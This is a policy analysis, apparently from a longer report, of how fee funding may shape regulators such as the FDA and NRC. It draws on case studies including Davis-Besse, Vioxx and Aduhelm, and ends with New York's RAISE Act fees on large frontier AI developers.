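The results were worse than in 2015 in all 12 categories that the consultants could compare, and significantly worse in nine. This was the largest decline between consecutive surveys so far. The share of favorable answers about recruiting, keeping and developing staff fell by 18 percentage points to 41 percent, and the share about management fell by 10 points. Even so, 77 percent of answers about employees' commitment to their work and the agency were favorable.

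Fewer than half of the answers were favorable in the "quality focus" category, which covers whether staff sacrifice good work to meet a deadline or to serve a personal or political agenda. The score was still nine points above the average for American employers. Most questions in the FDA surveys had no such benchmark, so it is hard to know whether it is unusual that 21 percent of reviewers reported little room for dissent.

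In every category, senior executives scored at least 10 points above the agency average and non-supervisors scored below it. An inquiry that relied mainly on managers would therefore have made the staff as a whole seem much happier than they were.

In interviews and group discussions before the survey, some employees feared that fewer inspections and tighter schedules would weaken the agency's safety work. Leaders replied that the changes would make the agency more efficient without lowering safety standards. Both groups worried about how a shrinking industry would affect jobs. None of the survey's 13 categories dealt with fees, and a tax-funded regulator would probably also shrink if it had fewer reactors to oversee.

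The survey took place five years before President Trump's order to speed up licensing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general put reform "while ensuring regulatory integrity" first among the agency's management challenges for fiscal year 2026. Lutz and Cole, of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, interviewed former commissioners, senior leaders and staff in spring 2025 and made recommendations on subjects including how the agency handles professional disagreement. They interviewed too few people to show how common any problem is.

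### How much the people who didn't answer matter

Employees who answer a survey may differ from those who don't, and the resulting bias could run in either direction. Unhappy employees may be more eager to reply, but frightened ones may stay silent. The HHS inspector general acknowledged that some reviewers might not have responded because they doubted that the survey was anonymous.

One way to see how much non-response could affect a survey result is to assume first that none of the non-respondents would have given a particular answer, and then that all of them would have.

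| Survey and answer | Replies | Reported share | Possible share of everyone invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS: pressured to approve a drug | 401 of 846 | 18% | 9% to 61% |
| Union of Concerned Scientists: asked to alter science | 997 of 5,918 | 15% | 2% to 86% |
| NRC: favorable answers on commitment to work | 2,132 of 2,802 | 77% | 59% to 82% |

The true shares are unlikely to be near these extremes, but the 2006 survey can't show whether a twentieth or a third of FDA scientists had received such a request. If the respondents to both surveys were truthful, at least 145 people had received one, and about 70 reviewers in the HHS survey had felt pressure to approve. These numbers are large enough to justify an investigation, though they can't show that fees were responsible.

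### Davis-Besse

In the type of reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, control rods pass through nozzles welded into a thick steel lid. In early 2001, operators of similar reactors found cracks running around some of their nozzles. If such a crack went all the way around, pressure could eject the nozzle and let the cooling water escape. Inspecting the nozzles required shutting down the reactor. That August, the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect them by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait.

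Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refueled the reactor on March 30, 2002. The other six plants of the same make had all found cracks. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down by the end of 2001, and the agency's lawyers raised no objection. On November 21, the head of the NRC's staff sent the draft to the commissioners.

The order never took effect. *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), a report by the NRC's inspector general, reconstructs what happened. The president of FirstEnergy's nuclear company had told the NRC's director of reactor regulation that a shutdown before February would have a significant impact. An NRC manager then told the company about the draft order and asked what it could offer to avoid one. The company offered to shut down on February 16, run the reactor slightly cooler until then and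 assign an operator to respond to an accident.

On November 28, between 12 and 16 NRC staff members discussed the offer and voted twice. In the first vote, three people favored issuing the order over accepting the offer. In the second, everyone agreed that a nozzle ejection or other serious event was not likely before February 16. The director dropped the order. The three dissenters said they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection. In an independent survey in 2002, only 53 percent of NRC employees thought it was "safe to speak up," according to Public Citizen's *NRC Should Revoke FirstEnergy's License for Davis-Besse Reactor*.

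When the plant shut down in February, inspectors found cracks in 5 of its 69 nozzles. During repairs, workers found a hole that nobody at the NRC had expected. Acid from the cooling water had eaten through the lid's main layer of steel, leaving a hole about 5 inches long and 6 inches deep. Only a stainless steel lining three-eighths of an inch thick held back the reactor's cooling water at that spot.

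The inspector general concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the owner. One of the NRC's official performance goals was to reduce unnecessary burdens on licensees, and the director said staff should consider a company's costs when they could do so without reducing safety. The inspector general also found that staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although they could legally act without it.

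A regulator becomes more willing to accept risk when it gives more weight to the cost of delay or demands absolute proof of harm. In the earlier model of a single decision, the first habit raises the regulator's cut-off for an acceptable risk, and the second raises it almost to certainty.

NRC chairman Meserve (2003), replying for all five commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, rejected four of the inspector general's five findings. He argued that the staff had unanimously judged the delay safe, that the August request had allowed owners to justify a later date, and that the cracks were within the range staff had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by the hole in the lid, which nobody knew about at the time. He accepted only that staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the company's offer.

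Meserve was right that the hole doesn't prove the decision was unreasonable when staff made it. But the unanimous vote was on a narrower question than the one that had divided staff, and the NRC didn't write down its safety reasoning until a year later. The owner's costs plainly influenced the choice of date, but there is weaker evidence that those costs led staff to accept a risk they knew was too high.

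GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognized their importance. GAO called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of the report lacked balance.

Neither the inspector general nor Meserve mentioned the NRC's fees, even though the agency recovered nearly all its budget from licensees at the time. FirstEnergy owed its annual fee whether the reactor ran or not, so a six-week shutdown would have cost the NRC nothing. The staff were considering the company's income, not the agency's. Fees could have had an indirect effect if licensees had used complaints about the NRC's budget to get it to adopt the goal of reducing burdens. The inspector general did not examine where that goal came from.

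The NRC kept Davis-Besse closed until 2004, partly because FirstEnergy had been slow to restore a proper safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* points out that the plant's workers and the NRC's staff gave similar answers about dissent. Seventy percent of the workers felt free to raise concerns with management, and 69 percent of the NRC staff said they were willing to use the agency's formal procedures for disagreement.

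### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 after a study linked it to a doubling of heart risks. Two months later David Graham, an FDA drug safety official, told a Senate committee that the agency had failed to protect the public.

Graham described a conflict of interest inside the FDA. The office that approved a drug also decided what to do if dangers emerged later, so it had to judge its own decision. Graham's own office could study those dangers but could not order a company to act. This conflict could arise at any agency organized the same way, however it was funded. Graham also said it was part of the FDA's culture to treat the drug industry as a client. Fees may have encouraged that attitude, but an agency that works closely with companies could develop it without fees.

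PEER released the 2002 survey answers a month after the testimony and presented them as support for Graham in *FDA Scientists Issued Early Warnings on Drug Approvals*. The clearest support is that two-thirds of respondents lacked confidence in the FDA's monitoring of drugs after approval. They answered well before Vioxx was withdrawn, so hindsight can't explain their view.

The National Academies' 2006 report makes the best case for a connection with fees. It found that limits on how the FDA could spend its fees had contributed to a "troubling resource imbalance" between the office that reviewed new drugs and the units responsible for safety and compliance. These limits applied to Vioxx, which was too old to qualify for the monitoring money in the 2002 renewal. As a result, the FDA could not spend fee money on routine monitoring of the drug's dangers at any time in its five years on the market.

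Congress could have used taxes to pay for more monitoring, and more staff might not have helped if their office lacked the authority to act. The imbalance is a plausible reason the FDA was slow to respond, but it doesn't show that anyone protected Vioxx because Merck paid fees.

The National Academies committee preferred to have taxes fund safety work, because the public benefits from that work. If Congress wouldn't provide enough, the committee wanted Congress to greatly reduce the restrictions on fee money. The committee also suggested considering a small tax on prescriptions, and calculated that ten cents per prescription would raise more than $100 million a year. Such a tax would separate this funding from fee negotiations, though patients would ultimately pay it.

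As fees approached half of the review budget, an official at the drug industry's main trade association said the group did not want people to think the program was "industry-driven."

### Aduhelm

In June 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The agency's outside advisers had recommended against approval because the evidence that the drug worked was too weak. Biogen first priced it at $56,000 a year and later withdrew it after poor sales and continuing doubts about its benefits. The Petrie-Flom Center commentary reports that many experts blame corporate capture for the approval.

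Two House committees investigated and published their staff's findings in December 2022. The staff criticized the FDA for unusually close contacts with Biogen, some of which the agency had not properly recorded. They also objected that the agency and the company had jointly written a briefing document for the advisers, who were supposed to give an independent opinion. The recommendations concerned record-keeping and the handling of joint documents, not the FDA's funding.

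Biogen's own fees are an unlikely explanation, since the FDA collects the application fee whatever it decides and one more product adds almost nothing to its income. The terms attached to the fees are a more plausible influence because they include goals for meeting with companies during drug development. In the HHS survey, 94 percent of FDA respondents thought that early contact with companies contributed to an effective review. Regular meetings also give officials time to become committed to a drug's success, but the goals didn't require the FDA to leave contacts unrecorded or to write a document with the applicant.

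Pressure from patients could also explain the approval. Many people have Alzheimer's, their advocates wanted the drug, and there were few other treatments. Carpenter's model predicts that an agency will approve a drug more readily under these conditions, even if the agency is not trying to please the company.

The Petrie-Flom commentary describes a later dispute over Elevidys, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. The main trial missed its primary goals, and the FDA's reviewers found no satisfactory evidence that the drug worked for patients of all ages or for those who could no longer walk. A more senior official approved it anyway. After two teenagers died of liver failure, the FDA restricted the drug's use and added a warning.

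In both the Elevidys and Washington Mutual cases, frontline staff had identified the problem and a more senior official was unwilling to act on it. One respondent to the Union of Concerned Scientists' 2006 survey wrote that the people who damaged the integrity of the FDA's work were usually at the level of center director and above, and never the "low level" reviewers. More money for reviewers won't prevent this kind of failure if managers can overrule them without giving a convincing public reason.

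### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing everyone on board. In both cases a faulty sensor caused an automatic system to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft as safe.

The FAA doesn't charge manufacturers for reviewing their designs, so it had no certification fees to lose by being strict with Boeing. But it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. A House committee concluded in 2020 that this created conflicts of interest, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging.

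Boeing controlled the pay and careers of the people who checked its work, which put them in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors under the old system. The FAA relied on them partly because it had too few engineers to do all the work itself. A fee for design review could have paid for more government engineers and reduced that reliance, but the FAA would then have had to negotiate its own budget with Boeing.

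## What the payers asked for and what they got

The FDA negotiates its budget with the drug industry every five years. The talks produce minutes, comments and a formal agreement, so anyone can compare what the companies wanted with what they received. The NRC doesn't negotiate its fees. The record of pressure on it comes mainly from budget fights in Congress, the agency's reorganizations and a presidential order.

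### How the FDA and industry negotiate a renewal

Federal law requires the FDA to negotiate with the regulated industry before Congress renews the drug fees. The transcript of the FDA's *Public Meeting on Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the meeting that opened the current round, describes the steps. After a public meeting, the FDA holds private talks with two trade groups, BIO and the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), and must post minutes of each session within 30 days. It must also meet patient and consumer groups every month during the talks.

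The talks produce a draft commitment letter, which lists the performance goals and other promises the FDA will keep if Congress renews the fees. The FDA publishes the draft, takes comments and sends a package to Congress by January 15 of the year in which the fees expire. In 2022 the package included a draft of the new statute and a marked-up copy of the old one, according to the Congressional Record (2022). Congress can rewrite any of this, but it starts from terms that the regulator and the companies have agreed on.

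In May 2026, consumer groups asked whether the FDA would publish its proposed changes to the statute along with the letter, before the package reaches Congress, according to FDA minutes (2026). The agency agreed to consider the request, though granting it would depart from past practice.

In *Drug Money*, a 2016 investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), Daniel Carpenter called the system "unique in the degree to which industry sets the terms of the agenda." POGO counted 70 closed meetings with industry between September 2015 and January 2016, and six with other groups. For the current round, the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists 57 sessions with industry from early November 2025 to January 8, 2026, and three with patient and consumer groups by January 9. Of the 57 industry sessions, 14 dealt with review before approval, 12 with finance and 6 with the safety of drugs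 already on sale.

These counts exaggerate the gap somewhat, because specialist teams met industry separately, often on the same day, to work out technical details. But companies used their meetings to negotiate the text of the letter, while the public meetings were mainly listening sessions built around FDA presentations, according to Ziaks, Koda and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*.

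That study covers the minutes of 22 public meetings held for the 2012, 2017 and 2022 renewals. Patient and disease groups made up about half of the registered organizations. Of the 54 attendees the researchers checked for the 2022 renewal, 45 (83 percent) had financial, leadership or collaborative ties to the drug industry. In the previous round, POGO found that more than 90 percent of the 42 participating groups received drug company money and more than a third had company personnel on their boards.

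A donation doesn't prove that a patient group speaks for its donor. AIDS activists were demanding faster reviews before the fees existed. Regulatory flexibility came up most often, in 18 of the 22 meetings, compared with 14 for monitoring after approval and 11 for speed. People with untreatable diseases have their own reasons to want flexible standards, which drug companies also want. The minutes are too brief to show whether industry money changed what any group asked for. Even so, the FDA could not rely on these meetings for an independent counterweight to the companies.

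### What earlier renewals changed

For *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2022), Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach read all the earlier renewal bills in full and picked out provisions that affected the FDA's authority or procedures. They also read the public comments and meeting minutes for the renewal then under way. The laws changed the evidence required for approval, the accelerated routes to approval, companies' role in FDA decisions, what companies may tell doctors, and when generic drugs can enter the market. They concluded that most of the policy changes favored industry by lowering standards, shortening approval times or involving companies more closely in decisions.

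The 1997 renewal offers clear examples. As a speaker from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, told the FDA in 2025, it let the agency approve some drugs on the basis of one well-controlled trial, when the accepted practice had been to require two. It also allowed companies to distribute information about unapproved uses of drugs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997*. And it gave the FDA its first mission statement, which combined protecting public health with getting products to market faster.

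Later renewals strengthened safety work. The 2002 law let fees pay for limited monitoring of newly approved drugs. The 2007 law concentrated on the safety of drugs already on sale, and also covered clinical trial databases and incentives to test drugs in children, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)*. A company that runs such tests can earn a longer period without generic competition. Doctors learn how to treat children safely, but other patients wait longer for a cheaper version, so even this one provision is hard to classify as good for industry or good for the public.

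The 2007 reforms came at the first renewal after Merck withdrew Vioxx and the National Academies criticized the limits on fee money. Stigler's theory would predict this timing, because an industry's advantage depends on voters' inattention and Vioxx had made drug safety front-page news. The five-yearly renewal gave both reformers and companies a chance to seek changes.

Andrew Kish, the FDA official who described the current negotiations at the 2025 meeting, said they involve "no discussion of policy." This need not contradict Mitchell and colleagues' findings, because the letter is only part of what Congress passes. Since the fees expire on a fixed date, legislators treat the renewal as a bill that must pass and attach other measures to it. The 2012 law had ten titles besides the renewal, on subjects including faster approval and drug shortages. The 2002 renewal was part of a bioterrorism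 bill.

The line between procedure and policy isn't always clear, however. In the letter for 2018 to 2022, the FDA promised to pursue "real-world evidence," meaning data from outside controlled trials, such as medical records. The promise was procedural, but it could eventually change what the FDA accepts as proof. POGO noted that it matched the industry's wish list, and Carpenter warned that using such evidence would amount to deregulation unless it followed the principles of good trials.

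An obvious objection to Mitchell and colleagues is that Congress voted for all these changes and could have rejected any of them. Patients also supported many of them. Companies can also win similar changes without a fee deadline. During the talks on real-world evidence, the industry was pursuing the same aim through the 21st Century Cures Act, an ordinary bill that became law in December 2016. The renewals may therefore have been a convenient way to enact measures that would have passed anyway.

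Mitchell and colleagues write cautiously that the FDA's dependence on fees, the urgency of each renewal and the industry's required role in the talks "may advantage the industry." Their review establishes the direction of most changes, which is part of what an allegation of capture requires. It doesn't establish that patients were worse off, and counting provisions gives a minor rule about meetings as much weight as a new standard of evidence.

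### The agreement for 2028 to 2032

At the July 2025 meeting, each trade group presented for about ten minutes, and the 19 speakers in the public session had three minutes each. BIO wanted predictable reviews and fees, better communication with reviewers and clearer explanations of the FDA's decisions. PhRMA asked for review times at least as short as the current ones and for more approvals in the first round of review. Consumer groups asked for performance goals on safety as well as speed, more fee money for monitoring, and the right to watch the negotiations.

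The negotiations ended by May 20, 2026, and the FDA published the proposed letter in August. The table compares some of the requests with the terms reported by Eglovitch (2026), in *PDUFA VIII*, and in the FDA's (2026) minutes of an April meeting with stakeholders.

| Request | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More approvals in the first round | PhRMA | An outside study of first-round reviews and new meetings about factories |
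| Better communication with reviewers | BIO | The FDA must give a specific reason for refusing certain face-to-face meetings |
| Review times as short as now, or shorter | PhRMA | No change to the main deadlines |
| Goals for the quality of safety monitoring | National Center for Health Research | Stakeholders still complained that the deal had no measures of public health outcomes |
| More fee money for monitoring | U.S. PIRG | Upkeep and improvement of the existing monitoring system |
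| A live view of the talks | National Center for Health Research | The talks stayed closed |

The companies did better than the consumer groups, but they mostly won help getting through the process. None of the terms in the table lowers the standard of evidence, and the main deadlines are no tighter than before.

The promised effort to reduce first-round rejections is the commitment most likely to affect safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the FDA rejects too many applications it will eventually approve, and that factory problems are a leading cause. Under the agreement, a company could discuss its factories with the FDA three to six months before applying, and again after an inspection. If a company fixes a fault earlier as a result, patients get the drug sooner and lose nothing. But if managers come to see every rejection as a failure, reviewers may approve a weak application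 to avoid one. In April, stakeholders asked whether the FDA was aiming for a particular percentage of rejection letters. Such a target would increase that danger.

Some of the terms could reduce the rush before a deadline. The Chamber's letter describes a commitment to give companies feedback on a drug's label one to two months before the FDA's decision is due. This could reduce the last-minute label changes that the HHS inspector general found among drugs approved in 2001. The FDA could also extend a deadline once at its own discretion, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). Earlier research on deadlines recommended similar grace periods. Both trade groups endorsed the agreement with these terms in it, so the industry doesn't always insist on speed at the expense of care.

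The talks about safety monitoring are more troubling because companies were negotiating over the budget of a system that checks their own products. The FDA uses this system, called Sentinel, to look for signs of harm in insurance claims and health records. In November 2025 it proposed using fee money to maintain Sentinel's capabilities. Industry made a counterproposal in December, and by January 28 the two sides had agreed on wording and, in principle, on resources, according to minutes from the FDA (2026). The agreement also provides for twice-yearly technical meetings about Sentinel between the FDA and industry. Stakeholders objected in April that independent researchers would not be allowed to attend.

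Other minutes show that the two sides worked closely on the text. In one session, the FDA accepted industry's revisions to the section on outside assessments, and industry accepted the FDA's revisions to sections on clinical holds (orders that stop a trial) and on drug names that could cause medication errors. By September the negotiators were presenting the result together. The agenda for the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2026) listed BIO and PhRMA representatives in the same session as the head of the FDA's new drugs office.

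### Staff cuts and White House priorities

Some of the terms came from the Trump administration. An applicant would pay half the usual fee if it had run at least one early-stage trial in the United States that began after October 1, 2027. Only U.S.-based companies could get the small-business waiver. In its list of sessions, the FDA describes the discount as an "America First" proposal by the agency. The current formula fixes the total before dividing it among payers, so a discount for some applicants would raise fees for others.

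The agreement also responds to the layoffs of 2025, which were made by the administration, not the industry. It would reserve money to restore the drug review program's staff to roughly its fiscal year 2025 level, with adjustments for people the agency had dismissed. The FDA could use that money only to hire and keep drug review staff. The payers' interests and the public's largely coincide on this point, because a shortage of reviewers loses companies money and makes reviews less careful for patients. In April, stakeholders doubted that the FDA could attract and keep enough qualified people to carry out its new promises.

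The draft could still change, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out, and Congress will settle the final wording. In November an FDA official predicted that the midterm elections would not affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

### Ending the fees or opening the talks

Criticism of the fees now comes from inside the government as well as from consumer groups. *Yale experts urge reforming* (Hayes, 2025) reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the secretary of Health and Human Services, has spoken against them. At the 2025 meeting, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, praised the program but wanted lower fees to make it easier for small companies and academic inventors to apply.

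Former commissioners on a 2007 panel also agreed unanimously that public appropriations would be better than fees. David Kessler, who negotiated the first fee law, told POGO that appropriations had been the FDA's "first, second, and third choice" in 1992 but were not realistic. He still thinks the fees have made the agency stronger on balance, but warns that "subtle biases" could creep in.

The choice is much the same today. Ziaks, Schwartz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reforming the Prescription Drug User Fee Program* that the fees remain critical to the FDA's work. According to Hayes, the four Yale researchers point to the layoffs and to budget proposals that would cut the agency's appropriations. If Congress ended the fees without replacing the money, drug review would lose more than three-quarters of its funding. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also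 defends the program in *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). It credits the fees with ending the understaffing that had delayed reviews.

The Yale group would keep the fees but change the negotiations. It suggests that the FDA include public representatives in its talks with industry and publish its responses to comments on the draft letter. It also wants closer scrutiny of drugs that go through accelerated programs and stricter enforcement of companies' duty to finish studies after approval. The FDA held only six public meetings during more than a year of talks on the 2022 renewal, although the law calls for one a month. It has met more often this time, with seven public meetings between November 2025 and May 2026. The researchers accept that openness could slow the talks but note that closed negotiations have also run late.

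Opening the talks would let outsiders see what each side gave up, which the current minutes often don't show. It would do less to reduce the industry's bargaining power, which comes from the expiry date. A consumer group in the room could object to a term, but the FDA would still need a deal in time to avoid layoffs. If most of the public representatives had industry ties, as they did in the last round, their presence could make an agreement look more independent than it was.

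### Pressure on the NRC

Reactor owners have no comparable negotiation. POGO contrasts the FDA's talks with the NRC's annual fee rule, on which companies can comment like anyone else. But the fee rule only divides a budget that Congress has already set, and the largest changes in how the NRC treats its licensees have followed pressure from politicians.

In 1996 safety lapses at the Millstone plant in Connecticut became a national scandal, and the NRC became stricter with reactor owners. The owners complained that its inspectors focused too much on paperwork and that its ratings of plants were subjective. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, a supporter of nuclear power who chaired the subcommittee that wrote the NRC's budget, told NRC chairman Shirley Jackson to expect deep cuts unless the agency changed its approach.

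The NRC began using a new inspection system in April 2000. The old ratings had relied heavily on the judgment of senior staff. The new system combined numerical indicators, such as how often a reactor shut down unexpectedly, with inspections focused on the equipment most important to safety. The industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, had proposed a similar system.

The order of events suggests that the threat sped up the reform, but it was not the only cause. The NRC had started reviewing its rating system in 1997, before Domenici intervened, and many safety experts favored focusing on the most serious risks. A less subjective system could also benefit the public.

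The threat may also have contributed to the NRC's decision to make reducing unnecessary burdens on licensees a goal in its 2000 strategic plan. Officials had that goal when they let Davis-Besse keep running in late 2001. The plan came two years after the threat, so a connection is plausible but not proven.

Licensees were then repaying nearly all of the NRC's budget through fees, so a deep cut would have saved taxpayers very little and reactor owners a great deal. The owners stood to gain whether Senator Domenici carried out his threat or the NRC gave in to it. But his power came from the appropriation, which a tax-funded agency needs just as much. If taxes had funded the NRC, he could have made the same threat and also claimed to be saving public money.

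Fees mattered more in the cuts that began in 2014. The NRC had expanded in the late 2000s to handle the many applications it expected for new reactors. Few of those projects went ahead, and several existing reactors closed in 2013. That left fewer reactors to fund a larger agency, and the industry complained that it was paying rising fees to a regulator with less to do. In 2014 the NRC launched Project AIM, a plan to become smaller and more efficient, and the commissioners later approved a long list of tasks to drop or scale back. Staff numbers fell by about a quarter between the mid-2010s and 2021.

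Here the payers had a direct financial motive, complained about their bills, and then got a smaller regulator. But the NRC also had less work, and any responsible manager would have reduced a staff hired for applications that never came. Showing that the fees distorted the outcome would require identifying safety work that the NRC gave up even though it was worth more than it cost. Neither the complaints about fees nor the safety fears that some NRC employees voiced in 2020 show that.

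The broadest intervention was President Trump's executive order of May 23, 2025, which directed the NRC to set deadlines of 18 months for deciding whether a new reactor may be built and operated, and 12 months for deciding whether an existing one may keep running. The caps on service fees were meant to enforce these deadlines. The order also directed the agency to reorganize and to reconsider the scientific model behind its radiation limits. The following month, the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners.

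Developers of new reactors had long asked for faster and cheaper reviews, and the order gave them both. But the president also had his own political reasons, including wanting much more electricity from nuclear power. The powers he used do not depend on who pays for the agency. The fees were only a source of complaint and, through the caps, a convenient means of enforcement.

### Two routes to influence

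The drug industry is unusual because the law gives its companies a place in the negotiations. The FDA must reach terms with them before a deadline, and POGO found it unclear what would happen if the two sides failed to agree. The NRC's authority to collect fees doesn't expire, so its licensees have no comparable agreement to withhold. They have to persuade a senator or a president, who may have other priorities.

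Drug companies can also lobby Congress and the White House, as they did over the Cures Act, so the negotiations give them an extra route to influence. In the current round, the FDA's largest payers spent months discussing how the agency should review their drugs and meet with them, while groups that wanted goals for patient safety could only comment. This is the strongest evidence that the terms of a fee law, as distinct from the payment of fees, can shift a regulator's attention toward the payers.

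The NRC's history suggests, though, that political pressure can change a regulator more abruptly than fees can. A senator's threat preceded a new inspection system, and a single order imposed deadlines that the industry had not obtained in decades of paying fees. Political pressure can also be harder to trace. The FDA must publish minutes of its talks with companies, however brief, whereas a reactor owner's conversation with a senator usually leaves no public record.

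Congress could make the drug fees permanent and have the FDA set its performance goals through ordinary rulemaking, with industry commenting on the same terms as everyone else. The companies would lose the leverage the expiry date gives them, so they would have more reason to take their requests to the appropriations committees and the White House, as reactor owners do. The public would also lose a scheduled opportunity to change the law after another drug safety failure like Vioxx.

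## Fees on AI developers: New York's law and the federal proposals

From January 1, 2027, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the largest AI developers to pay New York State for the cost of overseeing them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The charge is more like the NRC's fee recovery than the FDA's user fees, because it has no expiry date and the state doesn't promise the companies faster work in return.

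### What New York will charge for

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a "large frontier developer" owes the fee, meaning one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but pay no fee, so the large companies will cover the cost of handling their smaller rivals' reports.

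Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law requires the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, to assess the developers "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). A large developer that has not paid its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model anywhere in the state, and for a company this size that ban is the only serious threat. After a hearing, the state can also impose a penalty equal to the unpaid amount. The section sets a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for missing or false disclosures about the company, but not for late payment.

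The Act sets no budget for this work and no cap on what a company may owe. The governor, who proposes the state budget, and the legislature control the spending, because New York's constitution forbids an agency to spend money without an appropriation. Kaitlin Asrow, the department's acting head, said in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* (2026) that under the governor's plan, the office that will do the work, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), would be "a stand-alone office supported by DFS." If the legislature approves a larger office, the developers' bills will rise, as reactor owners' bills do when Congress enlarges the NRC, so developers have the same reason as reactor owners to want a small regulator.

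Developers may also dispute which costs they should be charged for. Asrow described DIGIT as a central body for digital safety and the governance of technology, which is a much broader role than administering one law. The department can charge developers only for the RAISE Act's share of its costs, but that share includes indirect costs such as management and rent, so someone has to decide how much of the rent is due to AI. Indirect costs can be large, as the NRC's hourly rate shows.

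DIGIT is very new. In September 2026, Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, who used to run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration site on November 10. The site requires a login, and the state's announcement named no registered companies (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*). The Act requires DIGIT to publish a list of the large developers that have filed their disclosures, so the public will eventually know which companies share the cost, but it doesn't require the state to publish what each one pays.

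The public will see little of the work the fees fund. The state's freedom of information law will not apply to incident reports or summaries of internal risks, and DIGIT's annual report, which starts in 2028, will contain only anonymized and combined information about incidents. If DIGIT received a worrying report and did nothing, nobody outside government would be able to object. Carpenter's theory of reputation suggests that industry money has the most influence on work that outsiders seldom notice.

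The law reduces this danger by having the state attorney general, rather than DIGIT, sue companies that break the Act's main rules. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The payment clause does not mention the attorney general's costs, so that office has no obvious stake in the fees. But the office depends on DIGIT for much of its information, and the Act only requires DIGIT to "consider" passing reports on.

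### How to divide the bill

"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the Act doesn't specify in proportion to what. The same department already charges other industries under a general law, the New York State Senate's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department* (2022). That law also uses the phrase for insurers, whose costs are "allocated pro rata upon all domestic insurers," as quoted in Counsel Stack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*. For banks, the department's head may choose the proportions that seem "just and reasonable," and a separate regulation explains the method, according to Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* (2020). DIGIT can write rules under the RAISE Act, so it could also define the developers' shares by regulation.

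The choice matters because so few companies pay the fee. Suppose the office costs $20 million a year and five developers share the bill. The revenues below are hypothetical.

| Developer's annual revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Rise in the others' bills if it leaves (equal shares) | Rise in the others' bills if it leaves (by revenue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $4 million | $10 million | 25% | 100% |
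| $50 billion | $4 million | $5 million | 25% | 33% |
| $30 billion | $4 million | $3 million | 25% | 18% |
| $18 billion | $4 million | $1.8 million | 25% | 10% |
| $2 billion | $4 million | $0.2 million | 25% | 1% |

When one of the 95 operating reactors closes, the annual fee for each of the others rises by about 1 percent. If one of five developers paying equal fees left, the fee for each of the others would rise by 25 percent. Equal fees would also take 50 times as large a share of the smallest company's revenue as of the largest's. Setting fees in proportion to revenue avoids that disparity, but one developer would then pay half of the office's costs.

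The risk is smaller than these percentages suggest. If the largest company left under the revenue formula, the second largest company's bill would double to $10 million, which is 0.02 percent of its revenue. The office would not lose the money, because New York recovers its costs from whichever large developers remain. A regulator that charged each company a fixed sum would instead have to cut its budget by a fifth or a half until the legislature stepped in.

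The small number of payers is more likely to matter in politics, because five companies can agree on what they want from DIGIT more easily than the owners of several thousand drug products can on what they want from the FDA. The five companies could agree without formal negotiation, for example when DIGIT proposes a new reporting requirement.

New York could also lose all its fee payers at once. Spangler reports that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 announced a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. If a court struck down the RAISE Act, or Congress overrode it, the state would lose its authority to charge anyone, whatever formula it used.

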